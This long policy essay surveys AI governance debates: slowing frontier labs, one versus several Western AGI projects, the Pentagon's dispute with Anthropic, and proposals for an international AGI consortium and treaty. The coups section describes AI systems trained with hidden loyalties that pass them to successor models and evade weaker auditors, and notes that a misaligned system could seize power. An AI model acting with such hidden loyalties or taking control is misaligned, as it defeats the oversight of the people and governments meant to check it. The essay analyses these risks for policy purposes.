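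One answer is that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues this in *How to pace the US frontier*, and ChinaTalk's estimate that about half of China's closeness comes from American help supports it. Copying can bring a follower near the leader but not past it. This is the best defence of Amodei's position, but it weakens as the gap closes, because a Chinese company that had caught up would have to rely on its own research and would be little affected by what American companies did.

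Sinha makes a different criticism, based on a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and Tegmark's institute. Its inputs are the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other will not, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Sinha places Amodei's essay in the last situation. He reports that in the model, this situation ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, and reducing its supply of chips does not end it. He observes that Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing accident information with Beijing.

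That criticism is fair about emphasis, but Sinha's summary leaves out another purpose of chip controls. Even if they do not change China's goals, they may limit its progress while the leader waits.

The timing is a greater problem. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years could make room for later negotiations on limits. In the same essay, he fears a swarm that could seize the internet within 6 to 12 months. If both forecasts are right, the coalition would reach its strongest bargaining position years after the danger arrived, so it would have to negotiate the narrow agreements first, while its lead was still small.

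### The three steps by December 2026

The first step has gone furthest. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's commitment, and six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October, on terms close to employees', according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz reports that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect its trade secrets. Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Sinha points out that bank examiners work for the supervisor. METR's researchers have access because Anthropic granted it, and David Sacks has noted that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with six technology companies in September, encourages similar steps but leaves the firms to police themselves, as the Associated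 Press reported.

The second step has produced proposals and some voluntary measures, but no common limit. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company supported Amodei in principle within days, but none of them named a rate of progress. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, so Amodei wants the government to give them permission. Trump called fear of AI a hoax. Sinha writes that an earlier plan for an industry regulator had already failed in August, after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company phoned the president to argue that it would entrench the three leading laboratories.

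On 30 November Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a power to block models whose safety measures were inadequate for their abilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for the blocking thresholds. Anthropic meanwhile postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and reported fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models, while Google had released four since mid-October. So far Anthropic's voluntary slowdown has mostly given its American competitors time.

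The proposals have drawn opposing criticisms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that the regulator would become the weak point, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Democrats will control the new Congress, which improves the chances of passing some law, but Trump can veto it.

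The third step amounts to a hotline for reporting AI accidents, which the United States and China agreed to set up in September, and a promise of further talks. No agreement backs any of Amodei's four levels. He applauds the hotline but still wants tighter export controls, which three bills before Congress (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) would impose. If Congress passes those bills before it passes any limit on American companies, the coalition will have put more pressure on China while the slowdown is still only a proposal.

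## Should the West have one AGI project or several?

People who want the West to lead in AI disagree about how many Western projects should build AGI. Amodei wants democracies to lead, but he would keep Anthropic, OpenAI and the others as separate companies under common rules. The Trump administration wants American dominance and has mostly left competing firms to pursue it. Even the "Manhattan Project-like program" that a commission recommended to Congress in 2024 would have paid several companies through contracts, without necessarily merging them. Aschenbrenner is unusual in wanting both American leadership and a single project.

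Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note that they updated in March 2025. They mostly use "Western" to mean American, and they define centralising as either merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. Either would need heavy American government involvement and might amount to nationalisation.

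### Racing at home and with China

A company that expects a competitor to release a better model next month has a reason to cut its safety tests short. A single project would have no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to do this. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is real but may be small, because teams inside one project may still race each other and a government can regulate a race between several companies. Competition can also help safety. It gives companies reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can recognise them.

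The larger the American lead over China, the less the United States needs to hurry, so speeding up now can allow a slower pace later. A single project that pooled the computing power of all the American companies might get far enough ahead to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work would be most valuable.

The slope that Cunningham and colleagues took from Epoch AI's data gives a rough estimate of what pooling compute could add. If three companies of equal size merged and put all their compute into one training run, they would have three times the compute each had alone, or about 1.6 doublings. At 4.5 points per doubling, the merged project's model would score about 7 points higher on Epoch's index, a little under half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The project could make this gain only once, and it would gain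 less if it kept much of its compute for serving customers, as companies do now.

China could also cancel the gain by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. A government project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams might produce fewer new ideas. China might try to slow the US project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson also suspect that a president who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to order a pause, however long the lead. This is their most serious doubt, because a lead makes AI safer only if someone uses it to slow down. They conclude that a single project could increase or reduce racing with China.

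### Theft of models

One project would give thieves fewer security systems to break, and it would have more money for security and access to the government's best protection. But it would be a more attractive target, so China might attack it earlier and with greater effort. Some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, so a project much larger than today's companies combined could be easier to get into. The government could also protect several companies, or make strong security a condition of developing AGI.

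Hadshar and Davidson think that a single project's models would be harder to steal but that thieves would put more effort into stealing them, and they can't say which effect is larger. They expect centralisation to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has both the resources and the strongest motive to steal the models.

In the online discussion of their note, one reader thought they were too optimistic about protecting several companies. A thief needs only one copy, so if several companies have equally capable models, all of them are only as safe as the least secure company. More projects also employ more people who could leak. Regulation solves this only if it brings every frontier company up to the standard of the best. A company well behind the frontier matters less, since its models are less worth stealing.

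### Concentration of power

A single project would combine resources now divided among several, and no competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems quickly and cheaply, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI than if companies were competing for customers. It would also become closely tied to the government. There is only one president, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, and officials can work more closely with one project than with five.

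Careful design could reduce these harms. The project might only train the basic model and test its safety, then share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Rules could stop it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But without competitors to take its customers, the project would share its models only for as long as somebody enforced the rules. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that convincingly explains what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring the rules.

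For this reason they think centralisation is probably bad on balance, though they are very uncertain, and they warn against being very confident that it would be good. Their conclusion also depends on their doubt that one project would make humans much less likely to lose control of AI, and on their view that the government could regulate and protect several companies well enough.

They haven't modelled how the risks trade off. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many people in the field would. Someone who put it at 50 per cent could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one project if it were even slightly safer. One reader objected that it doesn't matter which humans hold power if AI has taken it from all of them.

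### Fewer attempts and slower progress

Another reader applied Bostrom's urn to AI itself to argue for fewer attempts at AGI. Each attempt draws a ball, and some of the balls are misaligned systems, any one of which could be catastrophic. If three projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. A single project would then be safer even if its own chance were 20 per cent.

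The chances are unlikely to be independent, because the leading companies use similar methods. If a flaw in those methods makes AI dangerous, all three might fail together, and the number of projects would matter much less. A single project would also train many models, and each of them could go wrong. The reader accepted that the argument also depends on attack being so much easier than defence that well-behaved systems couldn't contain one bad one. Still, this is the best argument for a single project, because companies can't regulate away the risk of a mistake that none of them recognises.

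A third reader thought centralisation would greatly slow progress, and gave nuclear fusion as an example. Many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, but progress slowed to a crawl after supporters of one reactor design won most of the government's money. The reader considered the Manhattan Project a poor counterexample because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it. Someone else replied that fusion had lacked good enough materials, and that its difficulties had more likely led to centralisation than resulted from it. If a merger did slow AI down, people who want more time for safety should welcome it, but China would catch up unless it slowed down too.

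Others support a single project because they expect one anyway and want it done well. Hadshar and Davidson don't think a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs. Governments can also control military technology through contracts without owning one big project.

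They take more seriously the possibility that an intelligence explosion gives the leading company a decisive strategic advantage. One remedy they propose is to require the leader to sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, competitors would stay within about a year of the leader. If progress sped up, the leader might make that year's progress in a month, but its advantage in effective compute would still be at most tenfold. The rule would weaken security, because more companies would hold powerful models that someone could steal.

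### How a small group could seize power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine the worst result of concentrated power. They think AI systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons could let a few people, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei feared that AI would let dictators replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and Davidson and his co-authors think the same could happen in a democracy. A president might argue that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the armed forces might deploy them before anyone had settled what they should do if given an illegal order. People plotting a coup wouldn't need the whole army, since some coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could prevent other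 forces from intervening.

AI could also have hidden loyalties. If the head of a company had replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI, he could order that AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until some of them were running military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals, but Davidson and his co-authors say the models' deception is still basic and easy to detect. Detection will improve too, but it may not help if the auditors' own AI is much weaker than the company's.

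The last danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. If AI is improving very quickly, those internal models could be far more capable than anything public, and a small group could use them to plan a takeover, break into military systems or secretly build weapons.

All three dangers exist even with several projects, but Davidson and his co-authors think the risk is significantly higher with only one. No other developer would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty, and no competition would push the project to sell its best systems to others. In one of their scenarios, the American government merges AI development into a "Project Prometheus" and gives its director very broad authority. He replaces his staff with AI that answers only to him, builds loyalty to himself into the systems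 the military buys, and eventually has robots surround the White House.

A reader of that paper added that the plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and would no longer have people to keep the AI in check. A misaligned system could then seize power for itself more easily.

Hidden loyalties make the trust premise harder to defend. Aschenbrenner's answer to it is the American constitution. Obedient robots already weaken that answer, and robots with hidden loyalties might appear to follow the law while secretly serving someone else. Outsiders would need to be able to check how developers had trained the robots. Competitors could do some of this checking if there were several projects, but a single project would leave it to its own staff and to officials whose AI might be weaker.

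Davidson and his co-authors think a successful coup in the country that leads in AI could let the coup's leaders control the rest of the world, perhaps indefinitely. Calling the result a singleton is an interpretation, but it fits Bostrom's definition.

They advise governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, to prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup, and to avoid centralisation unless other risks make it necessary. They want developers to write limits into their contracts with governments.

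### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to describe a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits of this kind. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude in lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and officials had at most 180 days to remove it. The government normally keeps this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

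The Pentagon had issued its two designations of Anthropic under different laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in California struck down one because it punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about how governments should use AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work it considered authorised. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerns what Anthropic does, not why.

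The judges' fear resembles the fear of hidden loyalties. A company that can train a model to refuse some orders could also train it to serve the company's own interests, so the Pentagon had a reason to be wary, even if the limits were sensible. But companies now have a strong reason to leave such limits out of their contracts, because they could lose business from the Pentagon and its contractors. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), contractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk unless Anthropic wins its appeal.

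In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports his remarks and adds that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

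The Pentagon shut out Anthropic, a leading developer, instead of absorbing it, so their dispute has not brought a single project closer. Because there are several projects, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, keep its other customers and sell shares on the stock market in November, while the Pentagon could look for another supplier. If there were only one project, the military would have no alternative supplier, and engineers who objected to an order would have no other Western project to join.

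### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump has brought the companies closer to the government without merging them. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, which links the Department of Energy's laboratories with companies and universities to speed up science. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have pledged more than $2.4 billion to it, according to Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026). Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* contrasts AI development with the Manhattan Project, which the government began and ran.

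On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

"Super intelligence" here is only Trump's new name for AI and doesn't mean that anyone has built AI far beyond human ability. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the name where the law allows.

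On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its other leaders include Emil Michael and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. Clayton's reason for wanting America to lead was that "the risk of not being first is high."

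The force will coordinate federal work and won't be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. In November the Justice Department created its own task force to prosecute the misuse of AI and work with Clayton's group. When he announced it, Attorney General Todd Blanche said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports. By December 2026 none of these bodies had a mandate to build AGI, and the leading developers were still separate companies.

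Power can concentrate without a merger. Ferguson's commission can investigate the companies, Michael's department can exclude them from military work, and both men sit on a force that answers directly to Trump. One reader of Hadshar and Davidson had predicted this kind of outcome, in which the government gains control of the companies through many separate legal pressures without merging them. Several projects under the same political control would check one another's engineering but would do less to limit the president's power.

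In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman argues that the government should go much further, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that calls for political control accompany every major technological revolution. Neither position settles how many projects there should be, because a government could nationalise the companies and keep them separate. The United States has done something similar with nuclear weapons since 1952, when it set up a second design laboratory at Livermore to compete with Los Alamos. The two laboratories have examined each other's work ever since, but both answer to the same president.

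## One international project to build AGI

Since 2023, several writers have proposed that a group of governments build AGI in a project they own together. Such a project would not answer to any single leader, unlike the competing US nuclear weapons labs at Livermore and Los Alamos, which both answer to the president. In most versions, the member governments would also forbid everyone else, including their own companies, to build the most advanced AI, which would give the project a development monopoly. The proposals differ over how much the monopoly should cover and which governments should control it.

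### MAGIC and the "CERN for AI"

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest version. Its consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban every training run outside the consortium that used more than a set number of calculations, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Cloud companies would enforce the ban, since they already track the size of the jobs they run for customers. Members would also refuse to supply chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

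Hausenloy and colleagues want a ban, not just inspections of finished models, because a model might become dangerous during training. Inside the consortium, researchers would start from models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to match them with designs that people can understand and limit. They would build something stronger only after showing that these designs were safe, and would stop if they couldn't show this. The site would have no internet connection, and staff would accept background checks and a ban on similar work after they left. Any country could join and share the benefits, but only a small, vetted group would do the research.

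The paper's precedents are not reassuring. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but manufacturers had a substitute and could keep selling refrigerators. MAGIC would ask companies to give up their main product while the consortium tried to invent a safe replacement. The paper cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent for secrecy. That project employed about 130,000 people and stayed hidden from the public, but Soviet spies infiltrated it.

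Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave political feasibility aside and suggest only that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could lead to a treaty. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a wider set of policies that includes MAGIC and adds a worldwide cap on compute so that the consortium would not have to race anyone.

MAGIC would govern only advanced AI, so it would not be a singleton, but its members might still find it hard to control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one way to end a treaty restricting AI, and warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member state. It also notes that if the treaty could end only once a particular country had joined, that country would have great influence over how long the restrictions lasted.

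The more popular phrase is a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which is funded jointly by many governments. People use it for very different things. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has long hoped that developers would work together scientifically as AGI came close. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him answering "I think so" when an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. His proposal six months later was much more modest. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he wanted an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Competing companies would still build the models, so the body would not have a monopoly.

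The European version would not create a monopoly either. Even a bigger European project would add a competitor to the race, whereas MAGIC would end the race by leaving only one project. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, developed the idea, and its *CERN for AI* argues that competing in large general-purpose models costs more than any single European government or company can invest. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki complain that earlier, smaller plans focused narrowly on AI in science and academia.

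CERN is a poor model for a monopoly because it publishes its results and no treaty stops other countries from building accelerators. Its largest machine is unique mostly because nobody else wants to pay for another, whereas several AI companies are already funding their own attempts to build AGI.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting smaller. The United States and its allies would form a partnership with companies, begin with a pilot project, increase investment in stages, absorb the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. This order resembles Aschenbrenner's, but with allies in the project from the start.

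### What Intelsat was

The most detailed design is in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) by William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He models the project on the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which the United States and its allies founded in 1964. He and Rose Hadshar describe Intelsat's founding in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

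The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory, and a worldwide network would also spread American influence in poorer countries. The likely alternative was a private network owned by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mostly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

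Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. On 14 kinds of important decision it also needed members with another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, so the United States needed some European support. On some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans alone could delay them but not block them. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

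Permanent agreements replaced Intelsat's interim ones in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Forethought prefers Intelsat as a model to the Manhattan Project, which made a weapon, and to CERN, which does science, because it expects AGI's main uses to be commercial. Intelsat also shows that a country with the technology and money to act alone may still choose partners, and that a few countries can agree quickly if they leave the hardest questions for later.

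The comparison is weakest on what happens after the interim terms expire. All the parties expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up later influence that it expected to lose anyway in return for control at the start. If AI research speeds itself up, the leader's advantage grows, and it has less reason to give anything up at that point. Hadshar and MacAskill concede this and leave open whether members could enforce a promise against a partner with a decisive strategic advantage. The allies do have more leverage over AI, because the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its AI chips, while it needed hardly any foreign technology for its satellites.

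### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to AI and includes a draft treaty. MacAskill is sure many of his details are wrong, but he gives them so that others have something concrete to criticise. He defines AGI as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

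The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants China to join later. It could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at some international organisations. China could join as an ordinary member, since MacAskill presumes Washington would not accept it as a founder.

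Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the organisation's approval. To get approval, a company would have to let inspectors verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The limit is a thousand times as high as the one in the MAGIC proposal, published a little over two years earlier. This is partly because MAGIC's limit was meant to stop far more work, and partly because training runs had grown quickly. Both plans let the limit change over time.

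The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. That should put the project far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. It would also bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because he thinks extra time is worth most once AI systems can do safety research themselves. The plan may soon become unaffordable. On current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and one ten times larger would cost more than any group of governments is likely to pay.

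Several measures would stop the United States from taking over the project. Only half of the data centres would be in the country, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" that could shut down the data centres. The trained model's weights would stay encrypted and split among the founders, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

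MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing for the encryption. A computer encodes the key in a curve and gives each founder one point on it. To require six founders to recover the key, it uses a polynomial of degree five, *y* = *a* + *bx* + … + *fx*⁵, where the constant *a* is the key. Any six points determine the curve and reveal *a*, but five points are consistent with every possible value of *a*, so five founders learn nothing about the key.

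This protects a stored copy of the model much better than a running one, because a data centre normally has to decrypt the model to run it. American soldiers could seize a data centre in Virginia while the model was running. The kill switches are meant for that situation, but they work only if nobody on site has disconnected them, and the United States might never agree to them. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, describes a milder variant from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States might accept this more easily, but only because it would keep its own chips whatever the others did.

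Countries outside the project would count as "in good standing" if they had neither trained models above the limit without permission nor attacked members. They would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and the right to trade in AI products. The members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and to give outsiders a fair share of newly valuable resources. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

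The treaty would be temporary, as Intelsat's first agreements were. Members would have to settle permanent terms within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Five years could be too late, because in an intelligence explosion as fast as Chan and colleagues think possible, the project might make its most important choices long before the members renegotiated.

### Who could outvote whom

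Votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Half of that 10 per cent would be divided equally and half according to population. The organisation would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block any of them alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. These include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on the principles the AI follows, deciding when to deploy a model, and amending the treaty.

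If countries bought the whole 23 per cent, every share would carry a vote, and the United States would be 14⅔ points short of the two thirds needed for a major decision. The other eight founders have 15 points, so it could reach two thirds with their votes alone only if they were practically unanimous. It could also buy or win support elsewhere. The United States would be the only country able to block a major decision by itself. The other founders could not block one even with the support of every country in good standing, because together they would have only 25 per cent. If China bought the entire 23 per cent and all the countries in good standing supported it, they would have 33 per cent, which is still less than a third and too little to block a decision.

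The allies could lose their say if companies bought the shares. MacAskill does not specify whether non-voting shares count towards the total. If companies held all 23 points and those points were excluded, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or about 67.5 per cent.

| Countries voting together | All equity votes | Companies hold the 23 per cent and it drops out |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52%: passes ordinary decisions | 67.5%: passes everything |
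| United States and countries in good standing | 62%: passes ordinary decisions | 80.5%: passes everything |
| All nine founders | 67%: passes everything, barely | 87%: passes everything |
| Everyone except the United States | 48%: can block major decisions | 32.5%: can block nothing |

This would happen only if companies owned at least 22 of the 23 points, so a few sales to governments would prevent it. But the same problem could arise in two other ways. The equity goes on sale in stages, and if unsold shares don't count, the United States would begin with 67.5 per cent of the votes, while members were choosing a company and writing the AI's principles. The draft treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, which suggests that the 10 per cent for non-members might bring profits without votes. In that case the United States could pass major decisions alone once companies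 held 12 of the 23 points.

In MacAskill's summary, a major decision needs agreement from two thirds of the founders as well as two thirds of the votes, so any four of the nine founders could block one, however little equity they had. His draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes, which would let a United States with 67.5 per cent amend the treaty by itself. The omission looks like an oversight. Intelsat's rule was safer because it required 12.5 per cent on top of the American votes, however large the American share was.

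### Why governments might agree

MacAskill imagines that other democracies would form a bloc and then negotiate with Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. They would offer the United States a monopoly that it mostly controlled, along with money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Some could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or supply it to China, close their markets to American AI, or build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that ended America's dominance in airliners. A few might threaten to attack data centres.

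He admits that much of this looks unlikely now, and argues that governments would behave very differently if they thought superintelligence was near. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to keep seeing AI as something on the scale of electricity or the internet. In that case, the main attraction of an international project would be sharing the cost, which matters little while American companies can pay for their own training runs.

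The US government has also become used to making these decisions alone. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that the company needed two and a half weeks to negotiate their release. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. The government would therefore lose power if it gave eight allies a vote on when to deploy a model.

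Bostrom argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that government-regulated companies with shareholders around the world would be more practical than a project modeled on the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close.

### A narrower monopoly

A ban on all large training runs would stop useful AI along with dangerous AI. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill therefore suggests giving the project sole rights only to training runs that both exceed the compute limit and aim to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or create catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. He singles out AI research because he thinks it could turn a manageable advance into an intelligence explosion, and a small lead into a decisive advantage.

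Companies could train other large models if they accepted oversight. A looser option would ban the dangerous kind of model without requiring permits. MacAskill thinks either could work, because only a handful of companies can afford such training runs. Inspectors could test the models at intervals during training or work inside the companies. He compares the rule to the law against fraud, which courts enforce even though nobody can list every kind of fraud in advance.

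Governments would also pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, using grants, prizes or promises to buy. MacAskill's examples include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning and finding agreements that benefit both sides, which he calls "artificial wisdom". A rival country with better forecasting or negotiating tools might be easier to deal with. Companies could keep selling most of their products, so they would have less reason to oppose the plan.

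The plan is weakest in assuming that the dangerous ability can be separated from the useful ones. MacAskill worries that outsiders could retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things, and a reader of the note asked how anyone would define AI that meaningfully does AI research. Much of that research is programming, and programming agents are among the leading companies' main products. A rule that covered these agents would ban much of what the companies sell, while a rule that exempted them might allow the acceleration it was meant to prevent.

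### An AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, gives a deeper reason to care who owns the first AGI project. The argument assumes that developers can make AI do what they intend, and it has four steps.

1. Somebody has to choose the instructions that the first AGI follows. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final word, including when the instructions are unclear or need changing, so the board controls the AI and the later systems it helps to build.
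2. If the intelligence explosion is large enough, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence.
3. Unless other countries act fast, superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.
4. The project then decides what happens to the world. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models, but only if it chose to. In effect it has become a world government.

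MacAskill and Hadshar make the most explicit use of singleton reasoning in the period. "World government" is their own term, and treating it as a singleton is an interpretation, but their idea of a decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's, in nearly his own words. Bostrom gave reasons why the world might need a single point of decision. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that one could arise without anybody planning it, without claiming that the world needs one, and that governments should therefore set up the first project in a way that would do the least harm if that happened. They also treat the takeoff and conversion premises as possibilities serious enough to plan for.

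The step from superintelligence to a decisive advantage has the least support, and the paper calls its list of examples speculative. This step depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outsiders. A nuclear-armed rival might also act before the project was ready.

The step about instructions is uncertain, because MacAskill's draft treaty says that the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person, and an AI that followed this rule might refuse a board that tried to abuse it. But a two-thirds vote could change the rule. The company that trained the model might also have secretly made it loyal to the company, a danger that Forethought describes in its work on coups.

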